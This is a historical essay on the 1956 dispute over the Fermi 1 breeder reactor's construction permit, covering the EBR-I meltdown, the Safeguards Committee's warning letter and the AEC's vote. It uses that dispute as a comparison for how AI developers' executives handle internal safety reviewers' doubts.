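# The Fermi 1 licence dispute and internal safety sign-off at AI developers

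## The dispute and the terms of comparison

Fermi 1 was an experimental nuclear power station on the Michigan shore of Lake Erie, roughly thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. In June 1956, a committee of outside experts that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on reactor safety wrote that it had too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. In August, the AEC voted three to one to let a group of companies build it. Congress responded by rewriting the licensing law in 1957, labour unions fought the permit as far as the Supreme Court, and in 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted. The committee withheld assurance but did not advise against construction, and the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, needed two colleagues to vote with him, though short retellings tend to say that the committee wrote "do not build" and that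 Strauss acted alone.

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice. Employees whose job is to check a new system for danger report doubts, and an executive has to decide whether to go ahead anyway. How similar the cases are depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as exactly what the advisers wrote and what the people deciding wanted besides safety.

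### A regulator with something to promote

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made reactors and their fuel a federal monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and left the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with two jobs. It had to encourage "widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy, and it had to license private plants and protect the public from them. (It also built and tested nuclear weapons.) Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, had considered giving the two jobs to separate agencies. According to George Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), they decided against it because few people in the country had the technical training, and two agencies would have competed for them. With the technology so young, a separate regulator might also have worked at cross-purposes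 with the developer. The members considered a possible conflict of interest less serious than these problems.

The commissioners were strongly inclined to promote atomic power. One of them, Willard Libby, told his colleagues in early 1955 that "our great hazard" was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Their staff had the same mixture of duties. The Division of Civilian Application, under a lawyer named Harold Price, was responsible for both handling licence applications and promoting civilian uses of the atom.

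Private companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants, which would cost far more than coal or oil plants, at least at first, and would not make a profit for a long time. So in January 1955 the AEC announced its Power Demonstration Reactor Program. It offered to lend companies nuclear fuel without the usual charge for seven years, to do agreed research free in its own laboratories, and to pay a fixed sum towards further research. The law forbade it to subsidise construction directly, and because the sum was fixed, the companies bore the risk of overruns. Many Democrats in Congress thought this approach too slow and wanted the government to build prototype reactors itself. Strauss and the Eisenhower administration disagreed, so they had a political interest in private projects moving ahead.

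One of the first four proposals came from Detroit Edison, a large electric utility. Its president, Walker Cisler, was an engineer who had pressed Congress in 1953 and 1954 to let industry into nuclear power. Cisler organised two nonprofit companies and headed both. Atomic Power Development Associates, with forty-two utilities, manufacturers and engineering firms as members, designed the reactor. The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) was to build, own and run it. The project estimated its cost at $42 million, all of it private money, with a further $4.45 million of research support from the AEC, according to *Fermi 1 breeder reactor booklet from 1960* by the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2024).

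The AEC accepted the proposal for negotiation in August 1955 because it judged that the project showed enough promise of advancing reactor technology. PRDC did not apply for permission to build until January 1956, so the AEC had already selected the project as promising before it had to judge the application.

### A breeder reactor with sodium in its pipes

A reactor makes heat by fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium 235, the nucleus splits and releases more neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. These neutrons start out at about ten thousand miles per second. Most reactors contain a moderator, often water, that slows them to about one mile per second before they cause another fission. A fast reactor has no moderator, and most of its fissions come from neutrons still travelling at several thousand miles per second.

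A breeder reactor uses spare neutrons to make new fuel. Most natural uranium is uranium 238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. But when an atom of uranium 238 absorbs a neutron, it turns, after some steps, into plutonium, which can. PRDC's design surrounded a core of enriched uranium with a blanket of uranium 238, and the designers expected the reactor to produce at least as much plutonium as it used up uranium 235. In Touran's summary, the booklet argued that only breeders could make effective use of all nuclear material, while other reactors depended on costly uranium 235.

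The designers chose liquid sodium as the coolant because water would have slowed the neutrons. Sodium also carries heat extremely well, and it boils at so high a temperature that the reactor could run hot without high pressure in its pipes. But sodium can burn or explode when it meets air or water, and it becomes radioactive when it passes through a reactor core. The designers therefore added a second sodium circuit. Radioactive sodium from the core would heat clean sodium in a heat exchanger, and only the clean sodium would come near the water that made steam for the turbine. A leak between the clean sodium and the water could still cause a violent chemical reaction, but it would not involve radioactive material. A gastight steel building would enclose the core and the first circuit.

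The AEC had issued two construction permits for power reactors before PRDC's, both for water-cooled designs, and neither caused an uproar. *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (Hossein Nourbakhsh, Nuclear News, 2023) describes the PRDC reactor as far more technologically complex than those designs. No one had operated a breeder close to its size.

### Permission to build, then permission to run

A private reactor needed two approvals, an arrangement Congress borrowed from the Communications Act of 1934. The company first obtained a construction permit. After finishing the plant, it submitted a final hazards report, and if the AEC was satisfied, it issued an operating licence that allowed the company to load fuel and start the reactor. PRDC's 1956 construction permit authorised it "to construct, but not to operate", in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International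 Union* (1961).

The AEC's rules also let it grant a construction permit before all the technical information was in, provided it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build the plant without undue risk to the public and would supply what was missing. The agency allowed this because designs were still changing and nobody could write firm standards for reactors that did not yet exist. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told the Joint Committee in early 1956 that the agency would probably have to issue such permits for all the demonstration reactors over the next few years. Mazuzan and Walker remark that this looked less than cautious for such a dangerous technology, though the AEC thought its later checks were enough.

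In August the commissioners were voting on whether to let PRDC build the reactor, while the expert committee's doubts were about the safety of *operating* it. A commissioner could therefore accept all of those doubts and still vote yes, relying on the second approval to catch any problems that remained unsolved. The opposing worry is that a second approval is a weaker check once a company has spent tens of millions of dollars and finished the plant.

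### The experts and their powers

The AEC set up its first panel on reactor safety in 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller. The panel asked a reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show that it could not happen, then tried to think of a worse one. Friends of Teller's who were impatient for progress called the panel the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The AEC added another panel in 1950 to study reactor sites, and in July 1953 it merged the two into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (the Safeguards Committee).

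Members of the Safeguards Committee were part-time consultants with jobs elsewhere. The chairman, C. Rogers McCullough, came from the Monsanto Chemical Company. The three who examined PRDC's plans most closely were Harvey Brooks of Harvard, Manson Benedict of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Donald Rogers of the Allied Chemical and Dye Corporation. All four are among the ten names for 1957 in the *ACRS Committee Membership List* on the website of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. The members were outsiders, except that in late summer 1956 McCullough went on leave from Monsanto to become a full-time AEC official in charge of evaluating reactor hazards. He stayed on as chairman, which troubled some members.

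The committee could only advise. The AEC had created it by choice, and in 1956 it had no basis in statute. Congress gave it one the following year, largely because of Fermi 1, as Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026) recount in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*. Nothing obliged the AEC to publish the committee's reports. In Teller's time, the commissioners had also limited what they would ask. They wanted expert views on hazards, but did not consult the panel on how to weigh safety against the AEC's other aims, because they believed they could not delegate that authority.

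Still, the committee's advice was hard to dismiss in favor of the staff's, because the committee was the older body. Before 1954 the AEC had referred all reactor safety questions to the committee or its predecessors. The agency created its own full-time hazards staff only in April 1955. When that staff moved into Price's division later that year, it consisted of a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries. It grew to fourteen professionals within a year.

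### What an AI developer decides

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, which the developer commits before anyone knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The developer can then put the model to internal use, meaning that its own staff run it, perhaps to write software or help with research, while people outside may not know that the model exists. Release makes the model available to customers. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. Around these steps, safety reviewers test for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and someone with authority gives the sign-off, often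 under rules that the developer has written and published itself. Outside testers sometimes take part, but most reviewers are employees of the company whose product they are reviewing.

### Four kinds of failure and five questions

People say "they ignored the safety team" about events that have little in common, so it helps to separate them. The examples here are invented.

In an *override*, a decision-maker goes ahead with a step even though a reviewer with a formal role has advised against it or withheld assurance. For example, a testing team reports that it cannot rule out that a model would help someone make a nerve agent, and the chief executive releases the model anyway.

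In a *bypass*, a required review never happens, so there is no advice to override. For example, a manager might release a new model to customers in one country without sending it to the company's review board.

A *compressed review* takes place, but in too little time to serve its purpose, for example when testers who need six weeks get five days.

*Reinterpretation* means changing a safety rule, or reading it narrowly, so that it no longer forbids the planned step. For example, a rule might require extra tests for any "new model", and management decides that a much stronger system is only an update.

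The first definition includes withheld assurance because Fermi 1 would not qualify if an override required an explicit "no" from the reviewers. An employee who objects but has no formal part in the review is a dissenter, and proceeding despite that person's objection is not an override in this sense. A decision can be an override whether or not the advisers were right. Advisers can be too cautious, and their role is advisory only if their advice can be rejected. The kinds can also overlap, as when testers given five days instead of six weeks decline to give assurance and an executive proceeds without it.

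Five questions put the reactor and the AI cases on the same footing:

1. Did reviewers with a formal role advise against the step or withhold assurance?
2. Who decided, and with what authority?
3. What competing aim did the decider have?
4. Who disclosed the advice, and when?
5. What changed afterwards?

Disclosure affects how well the other questions can be answered. If nobody reveals what the reviewers advised, an outsider cannot tell an override from an ordinary disagreement that ended in consensus. Non-disclosure also skews the set of known cases, since we mostly hear of those where somebody was worried or angry enough to talk.

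### A public regulator and a private company

The AEC was a public regulator judging an applicant, whereas an AI developer judges itself. The law required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", and citizens with a stake in a permit could ask for a hearing and then go to court. Outsiders have no such rights over a private company's internal review unless a law or contract grants them. Unlike the commissioners, a company's executives and staff may also gain personally from a successful product.

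The AEC had its own stake in PRDC's project, so the gap is narrower than it first looks. It had chosen the project and was supporting the research behind it, and its chairman's policy depended on private reactors being built. The comparison seems strongest here, because in both settings people who want a project to succeed also decide whether it is safe enough.

The comparison is weaker on timing. PRDC did not expect to operate its reactor before 1959 or 1960, so the August 1956 permit left at least two years to run the missing experiments before anyone loaded fuel. A company that releases an AI model to the public has no such interval, because people start using the model the same day.

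## The safety committee's warning, 1955 to June 1956

Fermi 1's safety depended largely on how its chain reaction would respond if the core overheated. Many faults would correct themselves if heat slowed the reaction, but if heat sped it up, a small fault could melt the core within seconds. PRDC's designers had to extrapolate from a much smaller fast reactor in Idaho, and in November 1955 about half of that reactor's core melted during a test.

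### How heat feeds back on a reactor

*Reactivity* measures how far a reactor is above or below the point where its chain reaction just sustains itself. At zero, the number of fissions per second stays constant, and so does the power. Above zero, the power rises, faster at higher reactivity. Below zero, the reaction dies away.

Operators can control a reactor because some of its neutrons arrive late. Fission releases most neutrons instantly, but the fragments emit under one per cent of them later, some after as much as a minute or so. As long as the chain reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, the power rises slowly enough for people and machines to respond. If reactivity rises so high that the reaction can grow on the immediate neutrons alone, the reactor is *prompt critical*, and its power multiplies too fast for an operator to respond. Operators therefore keep reactors well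 below that point.

Heating a core changes its reactivity, because metal expands, coolant thins and fuel shifts position. The *temperature coefficient* is the change in reactivity for each degree of warming:

reactivity = starting reactivity + coefficient × temperature change

An example with invented numbers shows why the sign matters. On a scale where zero means steady power and 100 means prompt critical, a control rod moves slightly too far and leaves the reactor at +20. The power starts to rise and the core warms up.

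With a coefficient of −0.4 per degree, 50 degrees of warming gives 20 + (−0.4 × 50) = 0, and the power stops rising without anyone intervening. With a coefficient of +0.4, the same 50 degrees gives 20 + (0.4 × 50) = 40. The power then rises faster, which heats the core faster and raises reactivity further. After 200 degrees of warming, the sum is 20 + (0.4 × 200) = 100, and the reactor is prompt critical.

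A single coefficient can also combine effects that act at different speeds. Some effects of heat act at once because they take place in the fuel, while others begin only when the heat reaches the steel around it. Suppose the quick effects add 0.4 per degree and the slow ones subtract 0.6. When the core warms gradually, both operate, and the net coefficient is a safe −0.2. In a sudden surge, only the quick effects have time to act, so the reactor behaves as if its coefficient were +0.4, which engineers call the prompt coefficient. A reactor can therefore look stable in ordinary running and still be unstable in an accident.

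Experiments had already shown that one type of reactor could shut itself down. In 1953 and 1954 Argonne National Laboratory, which ran reactor research for the AEC, did more than two hundred tests on a small, open-air, water-cooled reactor in the Idaho desert. In some of them the scientists pulled out the control rod. The water boiled, the steam bubbles slowed the reaction, and every time it stopped before the fuel plates were hot enough to melt, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024). A fast reactor could not rely on this effect. It doesn't need a liquid to slow its neutrons, so boiling away the coolant does not slow the reaction in the same way.

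### The meltdown at EBR-I

The fast reactor in Idaho was Argonne's Experimental Breeder Reactor-I (EBR-I), which had run since late 1951. It was the first reactor to generate electricity, and Argonne used it to prove that breeding worked. Its core was about the size of a football.

Experiments on EBR-I, and calculations based on them, showed a positive temperature coefficient under certain conditions. Some calculations from 1954 and 1955 also pointed to a positive Doppler coefficient, according to Mazuzan and Walker, historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Doppler coefficient is the part of the feedback that comes from the thermal motion of the fuel atoms, which changes how readily they absorb neutrons. In early 1954 Argonne had installed a second core, made of a uranium alloy that held its shape better under radiation. *The EBR-I Meltdown* (1957), by Kittel, Novick and Buchanan,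 explains that the new fuel performed well but the positive temperature coefficient grew. Argonne then ran the reactor at various temperatures to find out why.

On 29 November 1955, Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, planned to heat the fuel to about 500 degrees Celsius to see whether it lost reactivity. To do this, he had to cut off the flow of coolant. He also had the staff disconnect safety mechanisms that would have shut the reactor down before it reached the test temperature. Zinn knew that a badly timed shutdown could melt the core and had told the AEC so. Touran (2022) notes that one automatic shutdown signal remained, but it was set too high to save the core.

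The staff were to *scram* the reactor (stop the chain reaction in an emergency) once its power reached 1,500 kilowatts or was doubling every second. When the order came, the person who received it misunderstood and used a slow, motor-driven mechanism to move the control rods. The man in charge saw the mistake and hit the fast control, which dropped the outer blanket of uranium away from the core. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the mix-up delayed the shutdown by two seconds.

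Nobody heard or saw anything. Fifteen minutes later, radiation alarms went off in the control room and everyone left the building. When Kittel and colleagues took the core apart, they found that 40 to 50 per cent of it had melted, at temperatures between about 850 and 1,400 degrees. Molten fuel had travelled five inches up and three inches down between the blanket rods. The core melted partly because the designers had put the fuel in steel jackets to save money, although they knew that uranium and stainless steel form mixtures that melt hundreds of degrees below uranium's own melting point.

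Argonne's analysts later calculated that the falling blanket had stopped the reaction. They estimated that without it, the burst would have released at least three-quarters more energy before the core's expansion ended it. It would have been some comfort if the melting fuel had stopped the reaction by spreading apart.

The eventual diagnosis was that the fuel rods had bowed. Each rod was hotter on one side than on the other, and because the reactor's structure held the rods at both ends, they bent towards the hotter side. This brought the uranium closer together, which raises reactivity in a fast reactor. Touran also describes an opposing effect, in which the plate that held the tops of the rods warmed more on its underside, bent, and spread the rods apart, lowering reactivity. But the plate heated up later than the fuel, so when the temperature rose quickly, the bowing came first, much like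 the quick and slow effects in the invented example.

Engineers could prevent bowing fairly easily, and in 1957 EBR-I received a new core with spacers to hold the fuel rigid. But when the Safeguards Committee had to give its opinion in June 1956, bowing was still only a suspected cause. The later diagnosis also left some details unsettled. In *The EBR-I Incident*, Lellouche (1975) reanalysed the data and got a far better fit by assuming that the coolant had also added reactivity late in the surge.

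The AEC learned of the accident the next day but did not tell the public. The news leaked in April 1956, and the editor of the trade magazine *Nucleonics* called withholding it "wrong in principle" because it had nothing to do with national security. By then, PRDC had already used the accident data to refine its design before applying for a permit in January, and an Argonne physicist had briefed its reviewers in person in March.

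### Fifteen months of questions

The committee had doubts about PRDC before the accident. Its three-man subcommittee on fast reactors, under Harvey Brooks, first met the company on 3 March 1955 and again in Detroit on 20 April. At first the subcommittee was encouraging. It gave preliminary approval for construction at Lagoona Beach, the company's preferred site, seven miles from the city of Monroe, and did not insist on building and running a prototype at a remote site first. But it strongly urged both the company and the AEC to do more testing.

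The full Safeguards Committee was harder to satisfy. On 30 June 1955 it found the site suitable in its water, weather and earthquake risk. But the company's case for safety rested on calculations, and the members warned that experiments had to confirm these before they could recommend operation so close to a populated area. They worried about the reactor's size, what would happen if someone loaded too much fuel, and whether the reactor would stay stable as plutonium built up inside it. They wrote that the experimental programme "ought to answer unequivocally" certain safety questions. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the members wanted much more work before they would even consider formal approval of construction. EBR-I melted five months later, which gave them evidence for a worry they already had.

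The subcommittee reviewed the design again in February and March 1956, after receiving the formal application. At a meeting in Detroit on 20 March, David Okrent of Argonne described the EBR-I experiments, and the participants discussed what the worst accident might be. Alfred Amorosi, technical director of the group that had designed the reactor, wanted more realistic scenarios for testing the containment building. The physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to the project, discussed British calculations of a meltdown after a loss of sodium. He thought the British estimate of the energy released was unrealistic and that a building might be able to contain such an accident.

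Another physicist on the PRDC team, Wayne Jens, had been working on three hypothetical accidents:

- The sodium boils out of the core, and the surrounding blanket squeezes the core together. Jens calculated a release of energy equal to five tons of TNT.
- A substance containing hydrogen gets into the core and drives reactivity up fast.
- Part of the fuel melts, falls to the bottom of the reactor, melts a hole in the chamber and collects into a critical mass, which is enough fuel in one place to sustain a chain reaction. The rest of the core then drops on top of it.

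Jens had not yet calculated how much energy the hydrogen accident or the falling core would release. The falling core was especially troubling because the melted fuel could restart the chain reaction after shutdown, in a shape that no control rod could reach. Normally, shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction for good, even though the fuel stays hot.

The subcommittee agreed that nobody could make an informed judgement of the reactor without further study of such accidents. Another consultant had only tentative results on how much radiation the neighbours might receive. The company's latest estimates of the temperature coefficients were unsettled. Both sides accepted that solutions looked feasible but needed far more experimental work.

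The safety committee disagreed with Walker Cisler and the designers about when the uncertainties had to be resolved. Cisler and the designers expected to run the reactor from 1959 or 1960. They believed they could resolve the uncertainties during construction, before asking for an operating licence, so they pressed for the construction permit.

### The letter of 6 June

The full committee met at Argonne's Chicago office on 3 June 1956. Cisler, Bethe, Amorosi and the company's head of nuclear engineering presented their case, and then the members conferred in private. The chairman, Rogers McCullough, turned their views into a recommendation to Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, in a letter dated 6 June.

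McCullough began by saying that the reactor was "a greater step beyond the existing state of the art" than any other of comparable power that an industrial group had proposed. The committee knew of no "facts or calculations" showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but said there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that PRDC could operate it there without danger to the public.

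These statements are compatible because the committee had no evidence that the reactor was dangerous but too little evidence that it was safe. It thought PRDC, which wanted to run the plant near two cities, had to supply the evidence of safety.

The letter was gloomier about the outlook. The company's plan depended on having the answers by the time it was due to apply for its operating licence. The members doubted that experiments would yield enough information by then unless the AEC expanded its research on fast reactors. Even if the AEC did so, they found it "impossible to say" whether the data would arrive in time.

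McCullough then set out what the committee wanted to know. It asked for "a clear demonstration" that a temperature coefficient as large and positive as EBR-I's could not occur in PRDC's design. It asked the AEC to study a new EBR-I core built to prevent bowing. It also wanted oscillator experiments, in which engineers raise and lower the reactivity in a regular rhythm and watch how the power responds. Because each kind of feedback has its own delay, the response can reveal effects that are hidden when the reactor runs steadily. The company would do these experiments first on a simulator of the PRDC design.

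The committee wanted a negative *prompt* coefficient large enough to prevent the fuel from melting. EBR-I had shown that a coefficient that was negative only after the steel had warmed up was not enough. The committee also wanted to know whether all the negative effects together could prevent a meltdown in any conceivable circumstances. It said that once the plant was complete, the company should raise the power gradually and collect data as it did so.

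The committee had also not seen enough evidence that the containment building would hold if the core melted and the molten fuel came together, making the chain reaction surge again, as in Jens's third accident. It proposed theoretical work and experiments with mock-ups to learn how a core deforms when it melts suddenly and to design a structure in which falling pieces could not reassemble into a critical mass. Argonne later did some research of this sort by deliberately melting fuel samples in a reactor named TREAT. Idaho National Laboratory reports that in one early series of tests for another breeder, the metal cladding around the fuel suffered little damage at 970 degrees but failed at 1,000, and molten uranium shot out forcefully enough to damage the fuel beside it.

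The last request concerned Experimental Breeder Reactor-II (EBR-II), a larger machine that Argonne was designing. The AEC planned for it to produce 15 megawatts of electricity, compared with 100 in PRDC's proposal. According to the committee, no other existing programme could provide operating experience with a powerful, compact fast reactor before PRDC was due to start. The committee asked the AEC to turn EBR-II into a true prototype of the PRDC reactor if the containment research proved impossible or its results were not reassuring.

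The AEC did not expect EBR-II to run until 1959, which Mazuzan and Walker judged much too late for it to serve as PRDC's prototype. The reactor did not start a chain reaction until November 1963, so if PRDC had followed the suggestion and waited for EBR-II's results, it would have missed its own target by at least three years.

McCullough noted that experience with fast reactors so far was "not wholly reassuring". The EBR-I accident did not bear directly on PRDC's design, but nobody had clearly established what caused the unstable coefficient, so nobody could rule out the same instability in the new reactor. He closed the letter by praising PRDC's readiness "to risk its capital and prestige" and warning it against steps bold enough to endanger the public's health and safety.

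### The split behind a unanimous text

The letter shocked the company, and it shocked the AEC even more because the committee had found fault with the agency's own research as well as the applicant's design. Harold Price, whose division handled the application, called the subcommittee to a meeting on 21 June to explain.

Brooks told the staff that every member had agreed to the letter, but that it was a compromise whose recommendations reflected the views of a more cautious majority. Manson Benedict belonged to that majority, and Brooks to a smaller, more optimistic group. Members differed only over the statement that it was "impossible to say" how likely the proposed experiments were to provide the assurance the committee wanted. Mazuzan and Walker write that Brooks put "his own confidence level on that conclusion" at "about 95%", while other members' confidence was "as low as 50%".

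The phrase "that conclusion" is ambiguous. Grammatically, it seems to refer to the conclusion that it was impossible to say, which would mean that Brooks, the optimist, was the most certain that nobody could predict the result. It would make more sense if Brooks was 95 per cent confident that the experiments would show the reactor to be safe and some colleagues gave them no better than even odds. On that reading the disagreement is large, because a member at 50 per cent thought the company might well finish its plant and still be unable to show that it was safe to run. On either reading, the figures express confidence in a research programme or in a statement about it, not the chance of an accident.

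### Brooks's two letters

Brooks doubted that the staff had understood, and a few days later he sent Price a detailed letter. He thought that with a vigorous research programme the AEC could settle the temperature coefficient question well enough for the company to run low-power oscillator tests in the finished reactor in Michigan. But he thought theory and experiment were unlikely to settle the meltdown question for everyone on the committee. Some of his colleagues would not accept the hazard until someone had operated a reactor much closer to PRDC's design than EBR-I was, and some wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. Brooks himself wanted to see results from EBR-II before the committee gave its final view on an operating licence.

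He wrote that he did not know whether the AEC should issue the construction permit. In his view, the committee's duty was to take the most conservative position on the danger to the public. The commissioners, "fully aware of what the risks are", should then decide what probability of an accident to accept, given the national importance of the programme.

There is a good case for dividing the work this way. Reactor experts have no special authority to decide how much risk the people of Monroe or Detroit should bear for the sake of cheaper fuel. If they let the programme's importance influence their technical advice without saying so, the commissioners would unknowingly count that importance twice. And a committee that always leans towards caution can speak freely, since it does not make the final decision.

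But commissioners who know that their advisers always take the most conservative view have a reason to discount any particular warning, and may mistake a serious one for routine caution. Brooks also assumed that the commissioners would understand the risk before they accepted it, but in June 1956 his own committee could not have told them the probability of an accident.

After reading the minutes of the 21 June meeting, Brooks wrote again, this time to the committee's executive secretary, to record an argument that he felt had not come across. He thought the one serious safety objection to licensing PRDC was the lack of a prototype. With a technology so new, he wrote, there were "likely to be serious surprises which were not anticipated by the designers", many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety. Experiments can answer the questions that people already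 know to ask, but Brooks saw a prototype mainly as a guard against problems that nobody had thought to test for.

This second letter helps explain how Brooks, an optimist, could sign the cautious text of 6 June. He was confident that the experiments would answer the known questions about the temperature coefficient and meltdown, even if some colleagues remained unconvinced, but he would not express the same confidence in the research programme as a whole.

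Argonne's recent history supported him. In July 1954, after those two hundred successful tests, its scientists deliberately destroyed their small water-cooled reactor, and the explosion was more powerful than Zinn had expected and of a different kind. The trouble at EBR-I came from the way the structure held the fuel rods, and the 1966 accident at Fermi 1 would begin with a loose piece of metal.

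Brooks admitted that the argument applied to every industrial reactor project, so it was "probably wrong to single out the PRDC reactor". Taken strictly, it would have required the AEC to hold back its whole demonstration programme until prototypes had run. A defender of PRDC could reply that Fermi 1 was the prototype, since the AEC had chosen it to learn how a large breeder behaves. That reply does not answer the committee's objection to the site. Engineers would learn from a surprise at any site, but far fewer people would be living near a remote one.

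## The Commission's vote to approve construction, 1956

Four commissioners decided on PRDC's construction permit. The AEC had five seats, but the mathematician John von Neumann was too ill to do much Commission work that year and died early in 1957. The other four were Lewis Strauss, the chairman; Willard Libby, who had warned against "unnecessary regulation" in 1955; Harold Vance, an engineer and businessman from the carmaker Studebaker-Packard; and Thomas Murray, the Commission's usual dissenter.

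Murray and Strauss quarrelled mostly about weapons. In *Letter From the Commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission*, Murray urged President Eisenhower to stop testing multi-megaton bombs and greatly speed up tests of very small ones. He was also the only commissioner who supported the Gore-Holifield bill, a Democratic proposal for the government to build and run six prototype power reactors. That summer, in an election year, Strauss and the administration could point to private projects, including PRDC's plant, as an alternative to government reactors.

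### Testimony on 28 and 29 June

The dispute became public at a budget hearing. The AEC had asked Congress for an extra $55 million for research on civilian power and $35 million for construction. A subcommittee of the House Appropriations Committee spent a week in late June questioning the commissioners. Clarence Cannon, the chairman of the full committee, favoured public power and was openly hostile to Strauss's reliance on industry. On 28 June, he complained that PRDC had no "intention of building this reactor at any time in the determinable future".

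Strauss replied that the company had already spent $8 million of its own money and would break ground on 8 August. "I have been invited to attend the ceremony; I intend to do so," he said. He meant to show that PRDC's managers kept their word, but he had also told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking for a reactor his agency had not yet approved.

PRDC had chosen the date more than a month before the Safeguards Committee met on 3 June, and its president, Walker Cisler, had told Strauss. Cisler assumed the permit would arrive in time. In mid-June, after the committee had sent its letter, he mailed invitations to guests including Eisenhower, Strauss and Senator Clinton Anderson, the Democrat who chaired the Joint Committee.

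Murray had another engagement on 28 June, so he testified on 29 June, with the other three commissioners in the room. Cannon asked whether PRDC could design and build a fast breeder. Murray answered that the breeder was an important part of the programme but that proving its worth would take more money. He supported this by reading out the conclusions of the Safeguards Committee's letter. The subcommittee had cut the $55 million for research to $15 million, and Murray asked it to restore the money so that the AEC could help solve "the problems of the Detroit Edison Company".

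Murray therefore first used the warning to defend the AEC's budget, and did not ask the subcommittee to stop the reactor. His budget request fitted the letter, in which the committee doubted that PRDC would get its answers in time unless the AEC did more research on fast reactors.

On the same day, however, Murray told Anderson about the letter. According to Anderson's memoirs, Murray did so because he felt that the AEC "intended to ignore the signs of danger and grant the construction permit anyway". Anderson had a long personal feud with Strauss, so he was not a neutral witness. Mazuzan and Walker accept that the letter's safety implications worried Murray, but think that his own animosity towards Strauss probably also played a part.

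### Who was allowed to read the letter

The Joint Committee had heard nothing from the AEC about the letter, despite its legal right to be kept informed, and it resented that Murray had read the letter's conclusions to a different committee. Its staff director, James Ramey, telephoned the AEC for a copy. When the agency took no action, Anderson demanded a copy in writing on 9 July.

Strauss, Libby and Vance discussed the demand on 11 July, without Murray. Kenneth Fields, the general manager, called it as serious "an inroad on privacy as any request we have had" and feared that licence applicants would begin to doubt the agency's discretion. Harold Price, whose division was handling PRDC's application, said that he had read the letter quite differently after talking to members of the Safeguards Committee, which was why he thought "documents like this ought to be privileged". Libby worried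 about what would happen when the AEC had to make "a decision contrary to the advice of our advisory committee". Price replied that this might not happen, because his staff and the committee usually argued a case through, sometimes changing the conditions, until both were satisfied.

The AEC's secretary, McCool (1956), recorded in *Recap of Meeting No. 1214* that the commissioners also decided at that meeting to ask the House Appropriations Committee to delete part of the transcript of Murray's testimony. McCool did not specify which part, so the request may have concerned something other than the reactor.

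On 13 July the AEC sent Anderson the letter but asked the Joint Committee to treat it as "administratively confidential". The AEC argued that disclosing advice still under review would damage the independence of its staff and advisers, and described Murray's disclosure as "unilateral". Ramey returned the letter the same day because Anderson would not accept it on those terms. Anderson then wrote to Strauss that there was "an overriding public interest" in letting Congress, local governments and people living near reactors know the facts about the hazards.

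Anderson had meanwhile told Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, what the committee had written. Williams was angry that nobody had informed him and asked the AEC for a copy. Fields refused on 17 July, but offered the public parts of PRDC's application and a meeting about safety. He explained that the committee's advice was only one part of the review. After the commissioners met again the next day, the AEC told the Joint Committee that it was requesting confidentiality, not requiring it. The Joint Committee did not reply.

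However, Price had already given PRDC a copy of the letter in mid-June, about a month before Fields turned down the governor. The commissioners learned this only in the autumn, when labour unions challenged the permit, and they decided they had no choice but to publish the letter. Price explained that an information paper had outlined the letter's contents and that he had believed the commissioners knew PRDC had a copy.

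Keeping such advice private may help experts write more frankly, and Price had reason to think that an outsider could misread a letter written as a compromise. But privacy protects advisers mainly from people who might press them to change their minds. In this case the applicant, PRDC, which had the most to gain from such a change, had a copy of the letter, and the state responsible for the people around the plant did not. Price could have defended giving PRDC a copy because it needed to know the committee's objections in order to answer them, but that defence would have been hard to reconcile with his argument on 11 July that such documents should stay inside the agency.

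### The staff's answer to the committee

Price's staff wanted to recommend approval, but first had to reconcile the committee's letter with their own more optimistic view. PRDC helped by amending its application on 11 July. The company acknowledged its responsibility to the public for the reactor's safety, summarised its planned experiments, and submitted a report on how the plant would contain possible accidents.

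The programme included many of the tests the committee had asked for. PRDC would study EBR-I's new core, run simulator and oscillator experiments, do more tests on the Doppler effect, and make theoretical studies of how severe a meltdown could be and how to cope with one. The AEC would expand its own work and use EBR-II.

In their paper for the commissioners, the staff addressed the committee's points in turn. They conceded that there was not yet enough information to give assurance that PRDC could operate the reactor safely at Lagoona Beach, and said that the company agreed. They described the step up in size from EBR-I as "of unprecedented magnitude". They accepted that solving the problems might take longer than PRDC's schedule allowed, but saw enough reason to believe that PRDC and the AEC could solve them before the company needed an operating licence.

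The staff were in one respect more pessimistic about meltdown than the committee. They doubted that the studies the committee had requested would "remove all possibilities of meltdown", or that any design could rule out a second chain reaction if the core did melt.

The staff relied instead on the containment building. From the studies completed by then, they concluded that it could hold the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that reviewers thought could happen. They used the same argument to answer Harvey Brooks, the chairman of the committee's fast-reactor subcommittee, who had written to Price on 17 July about gaps in knowledge that might emerge during the work. The staff expected gaps, but thought there was a "negligible probability" that these would make the reactor unsafe as long as it had its containment.

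This relied heavily on the building, which the committee had not been sure would hold. The staff had since received PRDC's new report, so they were not simply ignoring the objection. But a claim about the maximum credible accident depends on judging which accidents are credible, and the committee had asked for experiments because it did not think anyone could make that judgement yet.

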